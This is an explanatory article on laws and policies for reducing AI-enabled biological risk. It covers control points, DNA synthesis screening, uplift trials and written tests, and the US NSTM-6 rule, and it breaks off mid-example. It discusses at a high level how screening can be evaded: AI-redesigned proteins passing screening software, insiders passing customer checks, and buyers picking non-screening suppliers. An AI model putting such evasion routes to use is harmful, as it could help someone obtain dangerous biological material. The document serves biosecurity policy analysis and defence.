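# Laws, policies and advocacy for reducing biological risks from AI

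## How AI bears on biological risk, and where rules can apply

Laws and policies on biological risk from artificial intelligence (AI) aim to keep AI systems from making it easier to produce or release a harmful biological agent, such as a virus, a bacterium or a toxin. Some bind the companies that develop AI, but many bind others, such as scientists who apply for grants and companies that sell synthetic DNA, because a design harms nobody until someone makes it in a laboratory. The subject is part of biosecurity, which concerns the deliberate or unauthorised creation, acquisition and release of harmful agents. (Biosafety covers accidents in legitimate research.) Much of the difficulty is that the same tools serve good and bad ends. Software that tells vaccine developers how readily a new virus spreads could also help someone design a worse variant, as Carter and Butchello (2026) point out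 in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation.

### Two kinds of AI model

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can advise on biology among many other subjects. Users can ask it in ordinary language to explain a paper, plan an experiment or suggest why one failed. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected one such model, GPT-5, to an automated laboratory and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The cost of the ingredients for a benchmark protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

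A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data and produces predictions or designs. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, can also produce new sequences. Researchers used it to design a working green fluorescent protein, a type of harmless glowing molecule that biologists use as a marker. Its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

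A chatbot's developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests. Chan and colleagues argue that this works poorly for biological models, which process sequences and structures and have no representation of the user's intent, and that most safeguards therefore have to be outside the model. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) had already warned that rules written for language models may fit biological tools badly, because these tools take less computing power to train and their developers often publish them in full.

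The line between general-purpose models and specialized biological models is getting harder to draw. General-purpose models can now act as agents, planning a task and using other tools, including biological software, to carry it out. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, and laboratory experiments confirmed the designs. A law that assigns duties by type of model could miss a system that combines both.

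### From idea to agent

Someone who set out to make a biological agent would have to gather information, choose a design, obtain materials, build and test the agent, and produce enough of it to release. According to the evidence that Chan and colleagues review, AI helps more with the digital tasks in this process than with the physical ones. A control point is a stage at which a rule can apply, and the law can regulate different people at each one.

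The earliest point where rules can apply is training data. They can bind the laboratories that generate sensitive data, the databases that hold it and the funders who pay for it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting data into five levels. The lowest level would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restriction. Part of their case is that ESM3 performed noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data.

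At the model level, the developer is the one to regulate. Rules can require tests before release and, perhaps more importantly, govern how the developer releases the model. Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its code and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it, remove its safeguards and share copies that the developer cannot recall. Carter and Butchello would therefore allow full open release only for tools in the lowest of their four risk levels, such as a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules.

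For riskier tools, the developer or a hosting platform can keep the model on its own computers and control who can use it. The law can then require the host, or the cloud company behind it, to check users' identities and watch for unusual use. Few hosts are well placed to judge whether a stranger is a genuine scientist. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) suggests that hosts rely on the vetting research institutions already do when they hire, train and supervise their staff.

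Research approval applies to scientists, their institutions and the agencies that fund them. Under the US policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research, all three must identify and manage the most dangerous projects before the government awards any money, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. This control works on people who ask for permission but does little about those who never apply.

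A digital design starts to become physical material when someone orders DNA from a synthesis company, which makes DNA and RNA to a customer's specification. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between digital know-how and actual biological capability. A rule can bind the company, a reseller or the customer. But a benchtop synthesizer makes DNA or RNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside company need see the sequence or ask who wants it. Lawmakers then have to regulate the manufacturer, which can build a check into the machine, and the institution that owns it.

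Detection and response come last, when other controls have failed or someone has got round them. At this stage, a government mostly instructs its own public-health, border and police agencies, which can lack basic procedures. For example, US border agents may seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

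### How synthesis screening works

Nucleic acid synthesis screening means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, before the supplier makes or ships the material. Software first compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that help make a pathogen or toxin harmful.

US guidance on screening synthetic DNA has broadened since 2010, when it asked suppliers of double-stranded DNA to look for stretches of at least 200 base pairs unique to agents on government control lists. Later guidance, described in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness arm, also covers RNA and single-stranded DNA. It lowers the minimum length to 50 nucleotides (the single letters of the genetic code) and includes any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, whether or not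 the organism is on a list. Checking shorter stretches leaves less unexamined, but it probably also produces more matches with harmless genes, which someone then has to check.

The supplier also verifies the customer. Carter and Butchello write that, for a harmless sequence, good practice is to confirm that the buyer belongs to an institution. When a sequence resembles one from a pathogen or toxin, suppliers often ask for documents showing that the institution is legitimate and for its biosafety officer's signature. A person reviews the flagged order because a match doesn't show what the buyer intends, and people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reasons to buy parts of pathogens. The supplier then fulfils, delays or rejects the order.

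Records of DNA orders allow investigators to trace an order afterwards. To qualify under the US purchasing policy of November 2026, suppliers must keep these records for at least eight years and report flagged orders, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The records are also sensitive. Information security was one of six requirements for suppliers under an earlier US framework, according to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025). SecureDNA, a screening system that Chan and colleagues describe, can avoid some of this exposure by comparing an order with a hazard database without revealing the contents of either.

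Screening by comparison works best on sequences that resemble known ones. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some protein sequences redesigned with AI had got past suppliers' screening software in computer-based tests. The Hindustan Times notes that they did not show the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. Still, a supplier that passed last year's test may fail this year's, which is an argument for rules that require repeated testing.

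### Kinds of instrument

Governments and companies can put the same screening duty into instruments of very different force.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What usually follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Those who sign up to it | Criticism, or expulsion from the group |
| Technical standard | Nobody, until a contract, a buyer or a law requires it | Loss of certification or of the contract |
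| Funding condition | Those who accept the money | Loss of funding, sometimes a ban on future funding |
| Statute | Everyone within its scope and the country's jurisdiction | The penalties that the statute sets, such as fines |
| Treaty | The states that have joined | Diplomatic pressure, or whatever measures the treaty provides |

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. After scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002, private organisations took the first steps against misuse, and in the mid-2000s they developed screening software that gene suppliers could choose to use (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). When screening is voluntary, a supplier that opts out saves the cost and can undercut those that take part.

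A technical standard gives suppliers and buyers a shared set of requirements. The one most often relevant here is ISO 20688-2:2024, which covers the production and quality control of synthetic genes. *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists it among the international references. The standard carries more weight with conformity assessment, in which an authorised body checks that a supplier or tool meets it, so buyers don't have to rely on the supplier's own claims.

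The United States has so far relied on funding conditions. Its 2024 framework limited where recipients of federal life-sciences money could buy synthetic DNA (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), and the stricter policy of November 2026 replaced it. According to NTI, a breach of the new policy can bring immediate loss of funding and up to five years of exclusion, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties are heavy, but they fall on the buyer, so a supplier whose customers are all private can ignore them.

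Congress could bind suppliers directly by statute. S. 3741, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene suppliers to screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. Repealing a statute would take another act of Congress, whereas a later administration can revise an executive policy by itself.

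National laws apply only within a country's borders, and treaties only partly fill the gap. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological weapons, but it has no verification protocol for checking that members comply. It also binds only states, which must pass their own laws to regulate private suppliers. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that if the United States made screening a condition of access to its market, foreign suppliers might adopt it for commercial reasons, without a treaty.

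### Why one safeguard is rarely thought enough

Each control has gaps that another may cover. A person who downloads an open model avoids any check on users but may still have to order DNA, where another check can apply. Layered policy, which some advocates call holistic policy, therefore puts rules at several control points. Chan and colleagues say that no single layer is enough, and NTI's *Reducing AIxBio Risks* calls for "a layered defense at multiple points" in the research life cycle.

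Two checks together can miss fewer dangerous orders than either would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sequence check alone would miss 10% of 1,000 dangerous orders and a customer check alone would miss 20%. The sequence check lets 100 through. If the customer check also misses 20% of those 100, only 20 orders pass both, or 2% of the total (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02).

That multiplication holds only on a condition. The rule that always holds is:

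P(both miss) = P(sequence check misses) × P(customer check misses, given that the sequence check missed)

The last term equals the customer check's ordinary miss rate of 20% only if the two failures are independent, meaning that the failure of one check doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Suppose the buyers who get past the sequence check are careful and have also prepared a convincing identity, so the customer check misses 80 of those 100 orders. Its overall miss rate could still be 20%, if it missed 120 of the other 900. But 80 of the 1,000 dangerous orders would then get through, or 8%, four times as many as we get by multiplying the two ordinary miss rates. In the worst case, the customer check misses all 100 and adds no protection.

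In practice, different checks probably share some weaknesses. Chan and colleagues trace several weaknesses of sequence screening to "a common root cause", which is that it checks for similarity to known hazards when it would need to check biological function. Two screening programs from different companies may therefore fail on the same order. Pairing a sequence check with a customer check is better because they use different information. But customer checks can also share a weakness. Carter and Butchello modelled their checks on AI users partly on what DNA suppliers already do, and both rely on institutional affiliation. An insider with a real post at a respected institute might therefore pass both the model host's check and the DNA supplier's.

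Adversaries also choose where to place an order. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, an order sent to a random supplier would meet effective sequence screening about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid screening entirely. Monrad and colleagues therefore add the goal that a bad actor should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This is also a large part of the case for binding every supplier, since high average coverage does not help much against someone who can find a supplier that would let the order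 through.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of two checks independently and wrongly holds up 5% of legitimate users, almost 10% of them face at least one delay (1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975). Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. They propose requiring nothing at the lowest risk level and reserving demanding checks for the few tools at the highest.

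## What the evidence says about how much AI raises the risk

How strict the rules at each control point need to be depends partly on uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet. Researchers study uplift with written tests, which compare a model's answers about laboratory work with those of experts, and with trials, which compare people who can use AI with people who can't. The tests suggest that AI could help a great deal, but the trials have mostly found much less uplift. A large part of the dispute over the risk is about how to interpret that difference.

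In the early trials, people only wrote answers or plans. Chan and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of 100 people in which GPT-4 was at most slightly more helpful than internet access, and the difference could have been due to chance. They also cite an exercise by RAND, a policy research organisation, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI.

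### A laboratory trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. (An LLM, or large language model, is the type of AI behind chatbots.) From June to August 2025, 153 people worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

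Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group that had the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the separate safety filters that developers use to catch dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in that researchers commonly use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the AI industry's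 Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. That is four people against five.

### What four against five can rule out

If one more person had succeeded in the AI group and one fewer in the internet group, the AI group would have come out ahead, by 6.5% to 5.3%. The direction of the difference therefore tells us almost nothing. It is more useful to ask how large an effect could have produced this result. The risk ratio divides the success rate of the AI group by that of the internet group:

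(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. If five in every 77 beginners would succeed with the internet alone, the number who would succeed with AI could be anywhere from about one to 13.

So the trial is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models made beginners five or ten times as likely to succeed. But it can't rule out a doubling, which is about the size of effect the researchers had planned to detect. They had expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, or about 14 people against 31, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

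After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task would not give the effect on completing the whole sequence. For completing all three core tasks, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

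There were other signs of a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked within the tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached the step, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the organisation that ran the trial, calls the overall pattern a positive trend. That seems fair, although the steps aren't independent evidence, because someone who gets past an early one is more likely to reach the later ones.

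### Bad advice or lack of practice

One explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people gain by doing a job and watching others do it. Some of what participants reported supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced it would have helped.

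Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. They focused on the DNA assembly task because its first steps, choosing which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, can be done entirely on a computer.

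By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right pieces, and only 12 of them completed the task. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones, so some of the 44 failures that seemed to happen at the laboratory bench came from choosing the wrong pieces. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that only 29 had chosen both the right pieces and a method that could work. Dividing the 12 successes by 29 instead of 56 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%.

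The 41% is an upper bound, because people who made the right choices on the computer may also have been better at the bench, and some of those who chose wrongly would probably have failed later anyway. Still, the recount suggests that much of the failure came from the advice people had received rather than from poor lab technique. The trial's own results for growing cells fit with this. That task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 55.3% of the internet group managed it without any AI, compared with 68.8% of the AI group.

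Which explanation is right matters a lot for policy, because a new model can fix bad advice but not a user's lack of practice. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and handle poorly written questions much better than the older models did. They therefore think a new trial could find more uplift. But a new trial would also have to test whether beginners can follow the better advice in the lab.

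### What the written tests show

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio introduced in 2025. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, some with images. Expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, which participants in the laboratory trial could use, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a review of AI models for scientific reasoning.

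Models have improved since then. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of a 2026 model scored higher than every other model it had tried on the same test. SecureBio's public dashboard, which covers more than three years and nine companies, shows that leading models now outscore human experts and are still improving.

Some newer tests have models complete tasks with software, not just answer questions. On one of these, ABC-Bench, every AI agent tested did better than the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at automating laboratory work, according to Chan and colleagues. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that models do best on well-documented tasks that consist mainly of writing code, but are closer to the level of human experts on tasks that need biological creativity.

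### Why a test and a trial can disagree

A written test measures how well a model answers questions, while the laboratory trial measured how well people performed when using one. Even when o3 set its record on the virology test, it got more than half of the questions wrong. A beginner may spend a week following a wrong answer that an experienced virologist might notice and question. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the test questions in technical language and include the details that matter, which a beginner may not know to include. In the trial, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

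Laboratory work also involves a series of decisions, and one bad decision can spoil the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the right advice 90% of the time and a task needs ten correct decisions in a row. If the errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). People can recover from mistakes when a failed experiment shows them what to change. The trial allowed participants unlimited attempts, but they had time for only so many in eight weeks. Following correct advice also takes steady hands and clean technique.

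A February 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, in which beginners worked only on computers, helps to separate these causes. Chan and colleagues report that, across eight sets of biology tasks, participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. So beginners can get useful help from a model, at least when there is no bench work to do. But accuracy was low even with AI. *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a commentary on the study, puts it at about 17% with AI and 5% without. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the published multiple probably comes from a statistical model.

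Tests and trials also differ in how quickly they go out of date. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that written tests are the only evaluations that are easy to compare over time and between companies, and developers can run them on each new model before deciding whether it has reached one of their own risk thresholds. A laboratory trial takes far longer. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, says that the trial by Hong and colleagues needed four people's full attention for more than a year. By the time the results were published in February 2026, the models tested were no longer the best available. Money was less of an obstacle, as the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology test.

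### What would change people's minds

Many people in AI and biology think the danger is close. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined Nobel laureates and others in a 2026 open letter calling for a US law on DNA screening. They warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that goes further, arguing that people overstate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and that current models can already accurately guide a user through recovering a virus from synthetic DNA.

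Those who share this worry also point to what people have tried to do with AI. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September, of scientists using its Claude chatbot for work that could have helped develop biological weapons. But legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, as Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* notes in its account of reporting by *The Guardian*. The cases are evidence that some users want this kind of help, but not that the help made them more capable. If a large laboratory trial with current models found that beginners with AI still did no better than beginners without it, this group should lower its estimate of the danger.

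Others think that skill, equipment and materials remain the main barriers. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn through years of practice beside someone experienced. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) likewise describes the gap between what AI can compute and what happens in a physical laboratory as a significant constraint. The trial's design supports this view in one respect, because Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. A real attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and then make all the steps work together.

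This view would be much weaker if beginners using current models could complete a whole workflow, including setting up the laboratory, or if automation could replace skilled manual work. There are early signs of such automation. Chan and colleagues describe an AI system with a two-armed robot that grew cells about as well as people do, but this is still far from a machine that an untrained person could buy and use to make a dangerous agent.

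A trial of beginners is also weak evidence of how much AI helps people who already have training. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, argues in the *Guardian* reporting that AI amplifies existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it. Experts quoted there see a more immediate concern in organisations that already have laboratories and scientists. Skilled users, including researchers at Microsoft, also produced the AI-redesigned protein sequences that got past some DNA suppliers' screening software. Researchers would need to run trials with trained people to find out how much AI helps them. The gain might look small as a ratio, because such people start from a high level, but Chan and colleagues point out that a modest improvement for a well-equipped group could matter more than a large one for a lone beginner.

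There is also a case for acting before anyone knows how large the effect is. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's centre on AI and security, says in the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that nobody knows how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance or who will try to exploit them first, but that "the window for building preventive infrastructure is open now". RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) sets the aim of protecting against the worst cases while leaving room for legitimate research.

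This argument rests on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill ten million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance, the expected harm rises to 200 deaths a year, even though an attack remains very unlikely. But the size of this increase depends almost entirely on the starting probability, which nobody has measured. If that were 1 in 10 million, the same doubling would add one expected death a year.

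It is also unclear how much a skill uplift measured in a laboratory trial would raise the chance of an attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that subject experts and people with strong forecasting records associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. The estimated risk would rise by less than the uplift, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. The participants' risk estimates moved closer together after they saw the results of the 2025 trial and one another's forecasts.

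People who favor acting now might change their minds if a safeguard turned out to obstruct a lot of useful research, or if attackers could easily avoid it. Evidence on uplift matters less to them, though how much depends on the safeguard. The case for screening DNA orders, for example, goes back to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, long before today's chatbots. Limits on what an AI model may tell its users are harder to justify without evidence of uplift, because they reduce the risk only if the model offers something people couldn't easily get elsewhere.

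## The US rule on synthetic DNA bought with federal research money

For years, US suppliers of synthetic DNA could choose whether to follow government advice on screening orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. Once it is fully in force, anyone who takes federal money for life-sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, and a federal agency will test whether the suppliers' screening works. Labs and companies without federal money can still buy from any supplier, which is the starting point for most criticism of the policy.

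### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

Epstein and colleagues describe the history of US screening as a series of reactive steps by the government and private organisations. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter made the risk obvious by ordering parts of the smallpox genome through the mail, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. In 2009 a group of suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. The first federal guidance followed in 2010.

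In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that suppliers like his company agreed on the protocol for how responsible firms should behave and asked one another to follow it. He thinks the arrangement is useful but "largely an honor system". Following the protocol delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, which makes opting out tempting.

In October 2023 the US health department (HHS) widened its voluntary advice with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which set baseline standards for the synthesis industry and best practices for everyone else involved. Customers and resellers, for example, should verify that each person who receives a sequence of concern is legitimate and should keep a record of the transfer, according to ASPR. Manufacturers of benchtop synthesizers should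 check sequences before their machines make them.

Later that month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, which gave the advice some force by directing agencies that fund life-sciences research to make screening a condition of their grants. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) set out the details in April 2024 in its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. OSTP presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while gaining its benefits for synthetic biology.

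### How the 2024 framework worked

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explained to customers that, from 26 April 2025, scientists with federal grants would probably have to check that their suppliers followed the framework. The center's *Providers* (2025) lists six duties for suppliers: attesting that they follow the framework, screening orders for sequences of concern, verifying any customer who orders one, keeping records, reporting orders that look illegitimate, and protecting their information systems.

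The system depended on the attestation, which a supplier could post on a public website or send to the customer and the funding agency. The supplier had to update the statement by 1 January each year and promise to notify those customers and agencies within 72 hours if it stopped following the framework, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is only a few sentences long. In it, the company "self-attests to complying" and agrees to update the statement if anything changes. The company may well have screened thoroughly, but a buyer couldn't tell that from the statement, and no outside body had to test its screening.

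The framework was due to become stricter on 13 October 2026. Until then, suppliers had to check stretches of at least 200 nucleotides, and a stretch counted as a sequence of concern if its best match in a database was to a regulated pathogen or toxin. The minimum length would then fall to 50 nucleotides, and the definition would also cover sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, including those from unlisted organisms, according to Rutgers' *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*.

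The first definition is based on where a sequence comes from, while the second also takes into account what the sequence does. Software would probably still find most such sequences by comparing an order with known examples, so the change mainly affects which examples the database has to include. It is hard to decide which genes from unlisted organisms belong there, since many genes that help a microbe cause disease also serve ordinary functions in harmless microbes.

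### Eighteen months between two rules

Nine days after the framework's purchasing rule was due to take effect, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025 gave OSTP 90 days to "revise or replace" the framework. The order also led to the July 2026 policy on high-risk biological research. The passage Rutgers quotes calls for "a commonsense approach" and for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". OSTP had used the same three adjectives in 2024, so the two administrations seem to have wanted similar screening.

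The larger change was in enforcement. Executive Order 14292 set out penalties for grant recipients who break the rules, including loss of funding and a ban of up to five years. It also directed officials to plan for screening outside federally funded research, which a funding condition does not cover, and to propose legislation where they lacked the legal power to require such screening.

Two months later, in July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of recommended federal actions on AI. The plan's biosecurity section proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers with robust screening and customer checks. The government would enforce this requirement rather than rely on voluntary attestation. OSTP would bring the government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The Commerce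 Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with national-security agencies to evaluate AI models.

Advocates of stricter screening adopted similar language. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Weathers (2025) praised the order and called US dominance in DNA synthesis both a competitive advantage and "one of our most vulnerable frontiers". Hopkins attributes much of the momentum behind screening to such appeals to national security, which attract both parties, and to support from the industry.

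The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025, and the new policy took another 15 months. According to ChinaTalk, the administration scrapped the old framework and promised something more enforceable, but biosecurity then "largely fell off their radar".

Suppliers still had to prepare for the framework's October 2026 deadline, so "scrapped" may be too strong. On 2 October, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had promised guidance on the functional definition before the deadline but had not issued it. Without guidance, each supplier would have to decide for itself which unlisted sequences are dangerous. It might ship something harmful if its definition was too narrow, or delay ordinary research if it was too broad. The deadline came on 13 October, and the White House replaced the framework 23 days later.

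### What NSTM-6 requires

According to NTI, recipients of federal life-sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". The policy also applies to subrecipients, such as a company that receives part of a university's grant for its work on a joint project.

To qualify, a supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a verified screener, which is software or a service that compares the order with known hazards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards, decides which screeners to verify. It will also write the standards for screening and verification, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. If suppliers all use the same list, they are more likely to reach the same answer about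 the same order.

NIST will also red-team screeners and suppliers, testing them as an adversary might, for example by placing realistic test orders. Testing both matters because a supplier could use excellent software and still have staff who approve flagged orders without looking into them. NIST's program *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* was already under way when the policy came out, and Hopkins describes NIST's screening benchmarks as "maturing".

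Suppliers must verify their customers as well as their orders. A screener that flags an order reports the flag directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier reports any concern it can't resolve. NIST will standardise the reporting timelines and procedures.

Under the 2024 framework, reporting was up to the supplier, which might be reluctant to report a good customer. With direct reports, the authorities learn about a flagged order even if the supplier would rather not report it. They may also notice patterns across suppliers that no single supplier could see. But most flagged orders probably come from legitimate scientists, so investigators could receive many reports about harmless work.

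The minimum period for keeping records rises from three years to eight, which helps if someone bought the material long before an outbreak or an arrest.

The new rule for benchtop synthesizers is probably the largest technical change. Under the 2024 framework, the main check came when someone bought one of these machines. Under NSTM-6, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. Users can run it offline only in limited cases and under conditions that NIST has verified, because they might otherwise avoid the check by disconnecting the machine from the network.

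A violation can lead to loss of funding and exclusion for up to five years. It can also lead to a lawsuit, because NSTM-6 makes compliance part of the government's payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Under that law, someone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. A university that promised to use certified suppliers and knowingly did otherwise could therefore be sued, although a court would still have to decide whether the breach actually mattered to the payment.

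No part of the policy applies in full yet. It phases in over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a report in *Science*. Counted from 5 November 2026, that period ends on 11 October 2027.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same group, including subrecipients |
| How a supplier qualifies | Its own attestation, updated yearly | Certification, with a screener that NIST has verified |
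| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 on 13 October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Sequence of concern | Best match to a regulated agent; from 13 October 2026, also sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity (promised guidance still missing on 2 October) | List and algorithm that NIST maintains |
| Customer checks | For customers who order a sequence of concern | Suppliers verify customers |
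| Reports | Supplier reports potentially illegitimate orders | Screener reports flagged orders; supplier reports unresolved concerns |
| Records | At least three years | At least eight years |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on sale | Machine refuses jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised |
| Penalties | Ordinary grant conditions | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion, False Claims Act |
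| Timing | From April 2025, with stricter screening from 13 October 2026 | In phases, in full from October 2027 |

### One harmless gene, two buyers

The gene for green fluorescent protein, which biologists use as a glowing marker, is about 720 nucleotides long and harmless. Suppose that in November 2027 two laboratories want a copy, one at a university with federal grants and the other at a company with only private investors.

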